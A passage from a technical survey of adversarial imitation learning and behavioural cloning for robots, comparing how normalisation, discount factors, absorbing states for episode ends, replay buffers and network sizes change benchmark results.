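| Add gripper velocities | 41.3 | 62.6 | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| Remove image shifts | – | – | 38.7 | 25.3 |
| Remove wrist camera | – | – | 7.3 | 30.7 |
| Use BC instead | 5.3 | 54.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Use HBC instead | 1.4 | 22.7 | – | – |
| Use BCQ instead | 34.0 | 64.0 | 40.7 | 71.3 |

On Square with object poses, the choice among the cloning methods hardly matters, while adding velocities lowers the score by 41 points. With images, removing the shifts lowers scores on both tasks more than replacing BC-RNN with plain BC does. But some gaps between algorithms are as large as the input effects. A memory of past observations adds 54 points on Transport with object poses, and BCQ trails far behind in every column.

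These numbers don't undermine the study's own ranking, because all the methods received the same default inputs, but such differences in input can mislead readers who compare results across papers. BC-RNN scores 42.7% on Square with velocities and plain BC scores 78.7% without them, so a reader who saw these results in separate papers would conclude that memory hurts performance. The study changed the inputs only for BC-RNN, so it doesn't show whether velocities would hurt the other methods equally.

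*JEPA Policy* (2026) suggests that the choice of cameras can affect whether a new method appears to work. The method trains a policy to predict a representation of the future along with its actions. With wrist cameras only, it improved results on six of seven tasks and tied on the other. With fixed cameras only, the differences on the five usable tasks were all within 5 points. However, each result comes from one seed, and an identical configuration had varied by 17.5 points between launches, so the paper rightly treats the contrast as tentative.

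### Rescaling the actions

Many robot policies also normalise their actions. The network learns to predict scaled actions, and the program converts them back to physical units before the robot moves. The wrong standard deviation causes problems here too, but often by shrinking values instead of magnifying them.

*DUO Policy* (2026) combines human hand movements with robot recordings in its training data. The human movements are large, whereas the robot's are mostly small adjustments. Suppose the human movements have a standard deviation of 1 and the robot's 0.1, with equal amounts of each and means of zero. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.71, and dividing by it leaves the robot's actions with a standard deviation of only 0.14, so fine corrections contribute little to the training loss. The paper therefore normalises the two sources separately, though it doesn't isolate how much this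 improves success.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, did measure the effect of scaling. Their model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They compared three ways of scaling its actions on four real-robot tasks:

| Scaling | Standard deviation of scaled actions | Average success |
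|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.95 | 55.0% |
| 1st and 99th percentiles mapped to about −1 and 1 | 0.32 | 47.4% |
| Minimum and maximum mapped to −1 and 1 | 0.15 | 47.5% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to compression, since a few extreme actions set the range and squeeze the rest together. Compression would account for the top-scoring method's lead but not for the order of the other two, because percentile scaling left twice as much spread as minimum–maximum scaling and did no better. The 7.5-point difference is also small enough that part of it could be chance.

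The definition of an action mattered more. Models that predicted changes from the current joint positions averaged 55.0%, compared with 33.7% for models that predicted the target positions themselves. Describing actions by the gripper's pose instead of the joints made almost no difference on average (56.0% against 55.0%), but the better choice depended on the task. Scanning a barcode worked far better with joint actions (58.7% against 24.0%), while squeezing ketchup worked far better with gripper actions (81.7% against 41.7%).

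Wu and colleagues also compared whole models on nine tasks. On one of their two robots, LingBot-VLA 2.0 succeeded 34.4% of the time, compared with 30.0% for its predecessor, 32.2% for π0.5, a leading competitor, and 17.8% for GR00T N1.7. The gaps between the first three models are smaller than the effect of action scaling, though the comparison is rough because most of the tasks differ from those used to measure that effect.

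Normalisation errors can also go unnoticed. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a Toyota Research Institute study, the TRI LBM Team (2025) maps the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each action coordinate to −1 and 1 and clips the normalised values at ±1.5. The policy predicts 16 steps at a time, and each step has its own percentiles because later steps lie further from the robot's current position and vary more. Shared percentiles would compress the values for the first few steps, which matter most.

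After 1,800 controlled trials on real robots, the team discovered that a coding error had normalised some of the pretraining data with statistics from a different data source. Repeating the trials would have been too expensive, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. Using the correct statistics made little difference under ordinary conditions but improved results when the lighting, textures or camera positions differed from training. Testing only under familiar conditions would probably not have revealed the error.

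Choosing which recorded frames to keep can matter more than changing the model. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), cutting the idle frames from the start of each demonstration raised Diffusion Policy from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. In most failures of policies trained on untrimmed demonstrations, the arm never moved. But trimming doesn't help every model. When the TRI LBM Team removed similar frames in simulation, policies trained on a single task improved, while a model pretrained on many tasks got worse and more often carried out the wrong task. The team therefore kept the idle frames for pretraining and removed them for single-task training and fine-tuning in simulation. Applying the same rule to both kinds of model would have seemed fair but put one of them at a disadvantage.

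## The discount factor and the treatment of episode ends

The discount factor γ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. The treatment of episode ends sets what the agent receives, if anything, after an episode stops. Both affect how much the agent gains by keeping an episode going. These settings, combined with the sign of the learned reward, can lead the agent to stay upright or to fall over, regardless of what the expert did.

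### The effective horizon

The critic estimates the discounted sum of future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every reward were 1, this sum would be 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is about 33 steps at γ = 0.97 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking with distance. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and 5% at γ = 0.97.

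*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) equivalently describes discounting as a random early end to the episode. Rewards keep their full weight, but at each step the episode has probability 1 − γ of ending permanently, with no further reward.

The discount factor sets the horizon in steps, so the horizon's length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, or about 2 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second and 10 seconds for one that acts 10 times a second. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of engine control, therefore chooses a time span first and calculates γ from it. It also notes that a long horizon makes learning harder because more actions could have contributed to each reward.

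### Which discount works

In their wide sweep, Orsini and colleagues tried discounts of 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.997, which correspond to horizons of about 10, 33, 100 and 333 steps. They rank the discount among the most important settings. Values of 0.97 to 0.99 did well on all ten tasks, and their recommended configuration uses 0.97.

A discount factor of 0.97 gives a horizon of only 33 steps, but this is enough for a robot that should walk for 1,000, probably because the discriminator gives a reward at every step. The imitating agent can learn to walk without looking ahead to the end of the episode. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lower discounts can act as a regulariser but aren't feasible for long tasks with sparse rewards.

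Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to prefer a shorter horizon. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations and then finds a policy that maximises it. They tested two classical algorithms on small grid worlds where the expert's discount was 0.99. The best discount for learning was below that for every amount of expert data they tried.

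They explain this with a bound on how much worse the learned policy is than the expert. If R is the largest possible reward, γ₀ the expert's discount and γ the one used for learning, the bound has two parts:

- an error from limited data, proportional to R/(1 − γ)² and shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the number of expert examples
- an error from looking less far ahead than the expert, equal to R × (1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ)), which is the difference between the two effective horizons times R.

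Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97 makes the first part of the bound at least nine times smaller but raises the second from 0 to about 67R. No policy can be worth more than 100R here, so the bound is too loose to predict the best discount, though it shows why there is a trade-off.

Xu and colleagues also argue that a lower discount leaves fewer policies that could be optimal, which reduces overfitting. This argument fails under their definition of the policies. Any policy is optimal at any discount if the reward is 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for every other action, so lowering the discount doesn't reduce the number of policies that could be optimal. The trade-off doesn't depend on this argument, because the (1 − γ)² in the first part is enough to produce it.

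Their method for choosing γ is practical because it doesn't need the true reward. They hold back 20% of the expert data, try 20 values of γ, and keep the one whose policy disagrees with the held-back actions least often. This did almost as well as the best policy they could learn from all the data. Nobody has shown that it works as well for adversarial methods on robots, where each value of γ would need a full training run.

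Other recent work varies the horizon within a task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses an adversarial method in which the planning depth varies with the situation. It distinguishes this from changing the discount factor, which changes the weight on future rewards but keeps the look-ahead infinite.

### Four formulas for the learned reward

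Orsini and colleagues compared four ways to turn D, the discriminator's probability of "expert", into a reward. In the table, ln is the natural logarithm and h = ln D − ln(1 − D).

| Formula | Name | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| ln D | – | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |
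| −h × eʰ | FAIRL | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | either |

AIRL's formula is the sum of the first two formulas. FAIRL's gives the lowest reward to the most expert-like transitions, which looks backwards. It makes sense only as an average over everything the policy does. With a perfect discriminator, that average is highest when the policy's overall behaviour matches the expert's.

The theory behind all four formulas assumes that every episode has the same length. In Hopper and many other tasks, an episode can end early. Most programs then stop adding rewards, which is the same as giving a reward of zero for every remaining step. The agent therefore learns to survive if all rewards are positive, because continuing earns more than zero, and to end the episode if they are all negative.

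AIRL's formula can give positive or negative rewards, but most are negative at the start of training because the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents often learn to finish episodes early as a result.

The sign can even differ between implementations of the same algorithm. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny tasks in which an agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. They ran three public implementations of GAIL with mostly default settings and 15 seeds. Two matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task, while the third did the opposite.

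### How much survival is worth

If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, like the frozen one in the Hopper test, the reward −ln(1 − D) is 0.693 at every step. The table shows the total discounted reward from the start of an episode under this reward.

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.97 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| γ = 0.99 | 43.9 | 69.3 |

If the reward is the same at every step, surviving for 1,000 steps instead of 100 adds 58% to the discounted return at γ = 0.99 but only 5% at γ = 0.97. A lower discount factor therefore makes survival much less important when the return is measured from the start of the episode.

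When the robot is close to falling, the incentive to stay upright is large at both discounts. If its next action makes it fall, it earns 0.693 once. If it recovers and walks for another 1,000 steps, it earns 69.3 at γ = 0.99 or 23.1 at γ = 0.97, which is 100 or 33 times as much. The critic learns values for these late states too, so the robot learns to balance even at the lower discount. If the reward is ln D instead, all these numbers are negative and the robot does best by falling immediately.

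A positive reward can also keep an agent from finishing a task, as an example from Kostrikov and colleagues shows. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A discriminator trained on these two paths gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, so the agent learns to keep moving between states 1 and 2.

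The detour gives the agent a higher return unless γ is below about 0.73. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) derive a threshold of 0.62 for an agent that loops forever, assuming an idealised discriminator, in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Both values are far below the range that works in practice, so lowering γ isn't a realistic solution.

### Giving the end of an episode a learned reward

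Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by letting the discriminator judge the end of an episode as well. Their correction adds an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. It works as follows:

1. The program adds one extra number to every observation. This number is 0 during an episode. In the absorbing state it is 1, and all the other numbers are 0.
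2. When an episode ends, the program redirects its last transition to the absorbing state and adds a transition from the absorbing state to itself. It does this for both the demonstrations and the agent's own episodes.
3. The discriminator trains on these transitions along with the others, and so learns how expert-like it is for the episode to be over.
4. The usual formula converts its output into a reward, rₐ, for each step in the absorbing state.
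5. The critic learns the value of staying there forever, which is rₐ/(1 − γ). Ending the episode therefore adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the last ordinary reward, instead of zero.

If D is 0.5 everywhere, the agent now receives 0.693 per step after a fall too, the same as for walking. If the expert never falls, only the agent's data contain absorbing transitions. The discriminator then gives them a D near 0, so the reward −ln(1 − D) is close to zero after a fall. The agent still has a reason to stay upright, but it now comes from the demonstrations. In a task that ends on success, only the expert's data contain absorbing transitions if the agent never finishes, so the discriminator gives them a high D and the agent would receive a high reward for reaching them.

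The correction should apply only to real endings. Many simulators also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a standard library of environments, explains that the last state before the cut-off isn't terminal, since the episode could have continued. A program that confuses the two would move an expert that was still walking to the absorbing state, as it does an agent that fell.

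Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. With −ln(1 − D) and no correction, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly once the correction was added.

For step 5, the team also tried computing the absorbing state's value directly as rₐ/(1 − γ) instead of having the critic learn it, but found this much less stable. *LS-IQ* (2023), which learns a critic from demonstrations without a discriminator, does use the direct formula. It reports that an earlier method, which valued absorbing states at zero, failed to reach the goal consistently. *RAPID* (2025), which builds on LS-IQ for fast drone flight, reports that learning the value recursively often causes instability when collisions and arrivals are frequent. The better choice seems to depend on the method and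 the task, so both are worth testing.

### How the correction changes the ranking

Episodes can end early in five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues used: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen task. An episode ends when the robot falls or the hand drops the pen, so longer episodes usually mean better behaviour.

Without the absorbing state, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks. Adding the absorbing state removed this lead. The researchers conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias towards survival rather than from imitating the expert. With the absorbing state, AIRL's formula did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, and ln D was only slightly behind. The −ln(1 − D) formula fell behind on Humanoid and the pen task, but did best with human demonstrations.

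A researcher who compared reward formulas on these five tasks without the correction would therefore have recommended −ln(1 − D), but with the correction the comparison favours AIRL's formula. The treatment of episode ends might also affect the dispute over gradient penalties. Blondé and colleagues set γ to 0 at the end of an episode, so nothing after it had any value, whereas the large sweep's direct comparison of regularisers used the absorbing state.

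The ranking of discounts may also partly reflect survival bias, because the sweep pooled agents with and without the correction. Splitting the results by both discount and correction would show how large this effect is, but the paper doesn't report that split.

### When a constant reward beats a learned one

Jena and colleagues tested the sign problem on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent has to reach a goal square, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. These two tasks end only on success or at the time limit. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the agent has to reach the goal, and touching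 lava ends the episode.

Some agents learned from a discriminator, and others received the same reward at every step and used no demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three seeds.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, −ln(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
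| Learned, ln D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC, with absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Learned, AIRL's formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The constant penalty of −0.69 beat the learned reward −ln(1 − D) in four of the five tasks, and both scored zero in the fifth. In Empty, the constant penalty matched the best learned rewards, because the agent can stop the penalty only by reaching the goal. In GoToDoor, it teaches the agent to open the nearest door, which is sometimes the red one. In RedBlueDoors, the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door straight away. The constant penalty never led to success there, and only the learned rewards could teach the agent the right order.

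DAC did poorly on GoToDoor, which Jena and colleagues attribute to its single absorbing state, which is the same whether the agent opened the right door or the wrong one. At γ = 0.99, the rewards for being in that state have a total discounted weight of 99, compared with 1 for the final step, which shows which door the agent opened. An absorbing state that recorded how the episode ended might fix this, but they didn't test one.

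The team wrote its own version of DAC on PPO, so the test doesn't cover the original off-policy method. It ran only three seeds, and the gap between AIRL's formula and ln D on GoToDoor is two or three episodes out of 60. AIRL's formula also worked here without an absorbing state, but its early negative rewards would do more harm in a task where the agent has to survive. Orsini and colleagues recommend a configuration that combines AIRL's formula with the absorbing state.

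Newer methods face the same problem. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robots that avoid completing a task because success would end their positive rewards. The remedy it describes is to shift the learned reward to be always negative. This is reasonable when success is the only way to end an episode, but risky when dropping or breaking something also ends it.

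*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) gives an example with costs instead of rewards. Every state costs 10 except the successful end, which is free. A demonstration that succeeds after four states costs 40. A slower success costs 60, and a failure after two states costs 30, so a learner that compares total costs ranks the failure above both successes. The paper pads trajectories to counter this.

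### What a benchmark with early endings can show

On a benchmark where episodes can end early, a high return shows that the complete program performs well, but doesn't by itself show that the learned reward captured what the expert was doing, because the rule for ending episodes already contains information about the task. According to the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation algorithms, an agent can solve some common benchmarks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative.

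The absorbing state makes comparisons between formulas fairer because it lets every algorithm learn from the demonstrations whether ending an episode is good or bad. But the ending still carries information that can make the task easy, so by default the library doesn't allow GAIL or AIRL training on tasks with variable episode lengths. It allows behavioural cloning, which learns from single transitions and can't exploit the ending.

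A stricter test gives every episode the same length, so a robot that falls stays on the ground until time runs out. A constant reward then gives every behaviour the same total, so the agent can't learn anything from it. The seals *User Guide* describes versions of standard robot benchmarks that remove clues such as episode boundaries. Training may take longer because the agent spends time in situations it can't recover from. The imitation documentation also accepts early endings when the rule is trivial and the task is hard, such as ending an episode if a robot falls while solving a Rubik's cube, as long as the researchers disclose this prominently.

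When researchers keep early episode endings, an agent trained with a constant reward is a simple control. On Hopper, such an agent reaches about a third of the expert's return, so a new method that reaches 0.4 of the expert's return provides very little evidence that it has learned anything more, whereas a score of 1.0 is clear evidence that it has.

A survival bonus can still be reasonable when the goal is to build a working robot. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) adds one to its motion-imitation reward to keep the robot from learning to end episodes early at the start of training, and *HuMBLE* (2026) also gives a constant reward at every step. In both cases the bonus is a separate term that other researchers can see and remove, whereas −ln(1 − D) builds it into the learned reward.

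## Replay buffers, data reuse and network size

The learned reward and the discount factor define what the critic must estimate. The accuracy of its estimates also depends on which past transitions it trains on, how often it reuses each one, and how large its network is.

### Two buffers

A first-in, first-out replay buffer holds a fixed number of transitions. Once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. Off-policy adversarial imitation uses the stored transitions to train the critic and the policy, and also gives them to the discriminator as negative examples, meaning behaviour that isn't the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues used one buffer for both purposes. Orsini and colleagues used two and set the size of each separately, trying sizes of 300,000, 1 million and 3 million transitions.

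If the learner's buffer is small and the agent walks well, the buffer soon contains almost nothing but walking. The critic then stops training on near-falls, and its estimates for them can drift. If the discriminator's buffer is small, early failures disappear from its negative examples. For example, if the agent once spent much of its time lying on the floor but no longer does, the discriminator stops being trained to give that behavior a low output, and the policy may drift back to it.

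In most environments, agents did best when the learner's buffer never discarded anything. The largest buffer was also best for the discriminator, and the recommended configuration uses 3 million transitions for both. The smallest buffer in the sweep was already fairly large, so these results don't show how much a buffer of 10,000 transitions would reduce performance.

They also don't show why a large buffer helps. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), a study of reinforcement learning, points out that enlarging a buffer increases both the number of transitions it holds and the age of the oldest policy that contributed to them. With one update per environment step, the oldest policy in a full buffer of 300,000 transitions is about 300,000 updates old, and in a buffer of 3 million it is about 3 million updates old. The benefit could come from more variety, from older data or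 from both.

### What the discriminator compares

In the original theory, the discriminator compares the expert with the current policy, but one that samples from a replay buffer compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies that filled it. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a correction that weights each stored transition by how likely it is under the current policy relative to the buffer. They left it out because these probabilities are hard to estimate and the weights can make training noisy, and found that the method worked well without it.

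In an invented example of what can go wrong, an expert makes moves A and B equally often, and the current policy already does the same, but earlier policies rarely tried B. For each move, a perfect discriminator outputs the expert's share divided by the sum of the expert's and the replay buffer's shares.

| | Move A | Move B | Other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Buffer's share | 40% | 10% | 50% |
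| Discriminator's output D | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Reward by AIRL's formula | 0.22 | 1.61 | extremely low |

If the discriminator saw only the current policy, D would be 0.5 for both moves and both rewards would be 0. With the buffer, move B gets a higher reward because it is rare in the old data, so the policy shifts towards B and away from the expert. The imbalance shrinks as the agent adds more examples of B, but more slowly when the buffer holds more data. If the agent made only move B, the two shares would become equal after 30,000 steps with 100,000 transitions stored, and after 300,000 steps with 1 million stored.

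*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) avoids the problem by using buffer data in both terms of its objective instead of one, so the expert's behaviour remains the best solution. In the large sweep, the biggest buffers performed best without any such correction, so on those ten tasks, keeping old failures in the buffer probably helped more than an accurate comparison would have.

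### Adding demonstrations to the learner's batches

The critic and policy can also train directly on expert transitions. This is common in reinforcement learning when the true reward is available, but Orsini and colleagues found only very minor gains in adversarial imitation. Where it helped, the best mixture usually had one expert transition for every 16 to 64 agent transitions. On Humanoid, scores fell significantly even with one expert transition for every 256 agent transitions.

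One suggested reason is that expert data mostly help when rewards are rare, whereas a discriminator gives a reward at every step. Another is that the discriminator may overfit the demonstrations and reward the expert's transitions too highly, and the critic then learns from those rewards.

The second reason is plausible because the learner reuses the same few transitions so often. The sweep's 11 demonstrations, each 1,000 steps long before thinning, contain about 550 observation–action pairs after it. If the learner trains on one expert transition per environment step, it uses each pair about 1,800 times in a million steps. At the recommended settings, it uses each of the agent's own transitions about 256 times on average.

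Pretraining the policy by behavioural cloning also helped very little in most environments. The cloned policy started much better than a random one but usually got worse quickly, because the critic and discriminator that guided its first updates were still random.

### How often to reuse each transition

Orsini and colleagues define the replay ratio as the average number of times the learner uses each transition. Each environment step adds one transition to the buffer, and each update draws one batch, so

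replay ratio = batch size × updates per environment step.

With a batch size of 256 and one update per step, the learner samples 256 transitions for every new one, which is a replay ratio of 256. The table gives the number of updates per step for other combinations.

| | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay ratio 64 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Replay ratio 256 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
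| Replay ratio 1,024 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers varied both settings in their third sweep, which trained about 80,000 agents. Raising the replay ratio helped up to a point that depended on the environment. For most batch sizes, the best replay ratio equalled the batch size, which means the learner trained on one batch per step (the diagonal of the table). At a fixed replay ratio, a smaller batch means more updates, which explains the contradictory batch size results described earlier.

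Other researchers define the replay ratio as the number of updates per environment step, so the recommended setting becomes 1 instead of 256. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) uses this definition and reports that ratios of 4 or more are now common among the best reinforcement learning agents. Someone who copied "replay ratio 4" into a program that uses the other definition, with a batch of 256, would get one update every 64 steps.

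High ratios may suit imitation less well because the discriminator usually trains as often as the critic, so more updates mean more passes over the same demonstrations as well as the agent's experience. However, doubling only the discriminator's updates helped slightly on the hand-manipulation tasks, so extra discriminator training isn't always harmful.

The replay ratio is an average, and buffer size affects which transitions are used most. In a run of 1 million steps with uniform sampling, one batch of 256 per step and a buffer that never discards anything, the expected number of uses for a transition collected at step t is 256 × ln(1,000,000/t).

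| Transition collected at step | Uses, nothing discarded | Uses, buffer of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 589 | 367 |
| 600,000 | 131 | 256 |
| 900,000 | 27 | 85 |

Keeping every transition in the replay buffer therefore means training mostly on old experience and learning more slowly from new experience. Doing so still worked best in most environments, perhaps because the latest discriminator recomputes the rewards for old transitions.

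A program can also group its updates to save time without changing the replay ratio. It can make eight updates after every eight steps instead of one after every step, which uses the processor more efficiently. This made training two to three times faster with almost no loss in performance. Groups of 16 or more had a small negative effect.

### On-policy and off-policy learners

The wide sweep compared PPO with three off-policy learners: SAC, TD3 and D4PG, a relative of TD3 whose critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. PPO needed significantly more environment steps to reach the same performance, while the off-policy learners did about equally well. The gap between PPO and the others held across random variation in dozens of other settings.

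Part of the difference comes from data reuse. PPO is nearly on-policy, so it collects fresh experience, makes several passes over it and then discards it. The sweep allowed 2, 5, 10 or 20 passes, so PPO used each transition at most 20 times, compared with an average of 256 for the off-policy learners. PPO's update relies on data from a policy close to the current one, so it can't simply make 256 passes, and its low reuse is due to the algorithm as well as the chosen setting.

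The sweep can't show how large that part is, because it fixed the replay ratio of the off-policy learners at 256 whenever PPO was included. Running SAC with a replay ratio of 20 would be a fairer test of the other differences between SAC and PPO. The tuning budget may also have favoured the off-policy learners. PPO had nine settings of its own to sample, while SAC and TD3 had four each and D4PG had five, so 13 random configurations were less likely to include a good one for PPO.

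Earlier comparisons also found a gap in this direction, though, so it is unlikely to be just a product of this sampling. Besides the tenfold reduction that Kostrikov and colleagues reported for DAC, Blondé and Kalousis (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, found that an off-policy method needed up to several orders of magnitude less interaction than GAIL. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) still attributes GAIL's inefficiency to its on-policy learner and proposes the same remedy, a replay buffer.

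All these comparisons count environment steps, which is the right measure for a physical robot, where every step takes time and causes wear. In a fast simulator, steps take little time, so PPO can still be a reasonable choice.

### Network size in adversarial imitation

In the wide sweep, all three networks had one to three hidden layers. The policy and critic had 64 to 512 units per layer, and the discriminator had 16 to 512. Size affected the three networks differently:

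| Network | Effect of size | Recommended size |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Little effect | 2 layers of 256 |
| Critic | Larger was significantly better | 2 layers of 256 |
| Discriminator | One hidden layer was best on all tasks | 1 layer of 64 |

The discriminator's width mattered much less than its depth, as long as it wasn't very narrow. With human demonstrations, however, narrower discriminators did significantly better. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the quirks of a person's movements are easier to overfit than those of a trained agent. They had human demonstrations for only two tasks, so this finding is less certain than the others.

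The amount of data available to each network probably explains much of the difference. The critic has a hard function to learn because it must predict the consequences of an action over dozens of steps, and the right answer changes as the policy and reward change. But it has up to 3 million transitions to learn from, and the agent keeps adding more. Extra capacity helps the critic fit this function.

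The discriminator has plenty of negative examples but only about 550 positive (expert) ones. With 256 expert examples in every batch and one batch per step, it trains on each one about 465,000 times in a million steps. On Humanoid, even one layer of 64 units has about 25,000 weights, or roughly 46 for every expert example, and three layers of 512 have more than 700,000. A network of that size can memorise the demonstrations instead of learning what they have in common. *Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* (2021) likewise warns that reusing buffer data makes the discriminator prone to overfitting.

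*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a theoretical reason to keep the reward simple. The number of demonstrations its algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions the learner has to choose between. For behavioural cloning, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies instead. A simple reward can therefore reduce the need for demonstrations even when the policy is complicated.

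The paper illustrates this on a 9 × 9 grid with a single demonstration. When each square had its own learned reward, imitation with practice in the environment did about as well as cloning. Imitation with practice did much better when blocks of neighbouring squares shared a reward, which cut the number of separate values from 81 to as few as 9. The true reward was confined to one corner of the grid, so sharing suited this task particularly well.

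A small discriminator can still learn an unhelpful reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, trained GAIL with PPO and several measures to keep training stable. The discriminator learned, reasonably, that staying close to the ball is typical of the expert, but the agent mostly drifted towards the centre. It scored 1.14 goals for every goal conceded, barely better than cloning at 1.05. The paper suggests that the discriminator may have distinguished agent from expert only by the size of their actions, a cue simple enough for even a tiny network to learn.

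### When policy size does matter

The same model-based paper contains a striking exception to the finding that policy size matters little. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment and trains the policy with SAC on simulated experience from that model. The paper changed the size of one network at a time and reports these returns, averaged over three seeds in the main experiments:

| Policy network | Reward network | Return |
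|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 2 layers of 256 | 4,170 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 2 layers of 128 | 4,110 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 1 layer of 256 | 4,125 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 2 layers of 256 | 705 |

Shrinking the policy to the size Orsini and colleagues recommend cut the return by 83%, while shrinking the reward network barely changed it. The return of 4,170 matches the paper's result on Walker2d, where two layers of 256 units were easily enough in the large sweep.

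The paper doesn't explain the collapse. It gives no separate size for the critic, so if both networks had the same width, a smaller critic could be the cause. It also doesn't report retuning the learning rate for the smaller policy. The appendix lists 512 units for both the policy and the discriminator, which matches none of the rows above. A comparison that changed the policy and critic separately would show whether this is a real exception.

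Results from reinforcement learning with other kinds of reward mostly support giving the critic more capacity. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger critics help and larger policies hurt. In its own experiments, enlarging the critic mattered more in two of three environments, but enlarging the policy mattered more in a large maze. It also found that bigger batches became useful as networks got deeper, so the weak effect of batch size in the imitation sweep may not hold for much larger networks. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) enlarged only the policy and, as expected, found no large improvement.

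### Recurrent policies trained by cloning

Behavioural cloning has no critic or discriminator, so the policy network has to learn everything from the recordings, and its size matters more. In the robomimic study, Mandlekar and colleagues changed two parts of BC-RNN, their cloning method with a memory. One change reduced the recurrent state, the list of numbers the network carries from step to step, from 400 numbers to 100. The other added two feed-forward layers of 1,024 units between the recurrent state and the predicted action. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that use object poses, with two other cloning methods at their own tuned settings for comparison.

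| | Square, experienced operators | Transport, experienced operators | Square, mixed operators | Transport, mixed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-RNN, default | 84.0 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| BC-RNN, smaller state | 81.3 | 47.3 | 58.7 | 27.3 |
| BC-RNN, added layers | 82.0 | 58.7 | 73.3 | 46.0 |
| HBC | 82.6 | 48.6 | 60.7 | 14.0 |
| BC | 78.7 | 17.3 | 52.7 | 11.3 |

On Transport with experienced operators, the smaller state lowers success by 24 points, which eliminates BC-RNN's lead over HBC. A paper that used a state of 100 would have reported a tie. BC-RNN keeps its lead over plain BC on every dataset under both changes. A researcher who tested only Square with experienced operators would have concluded that network size hardly matters.

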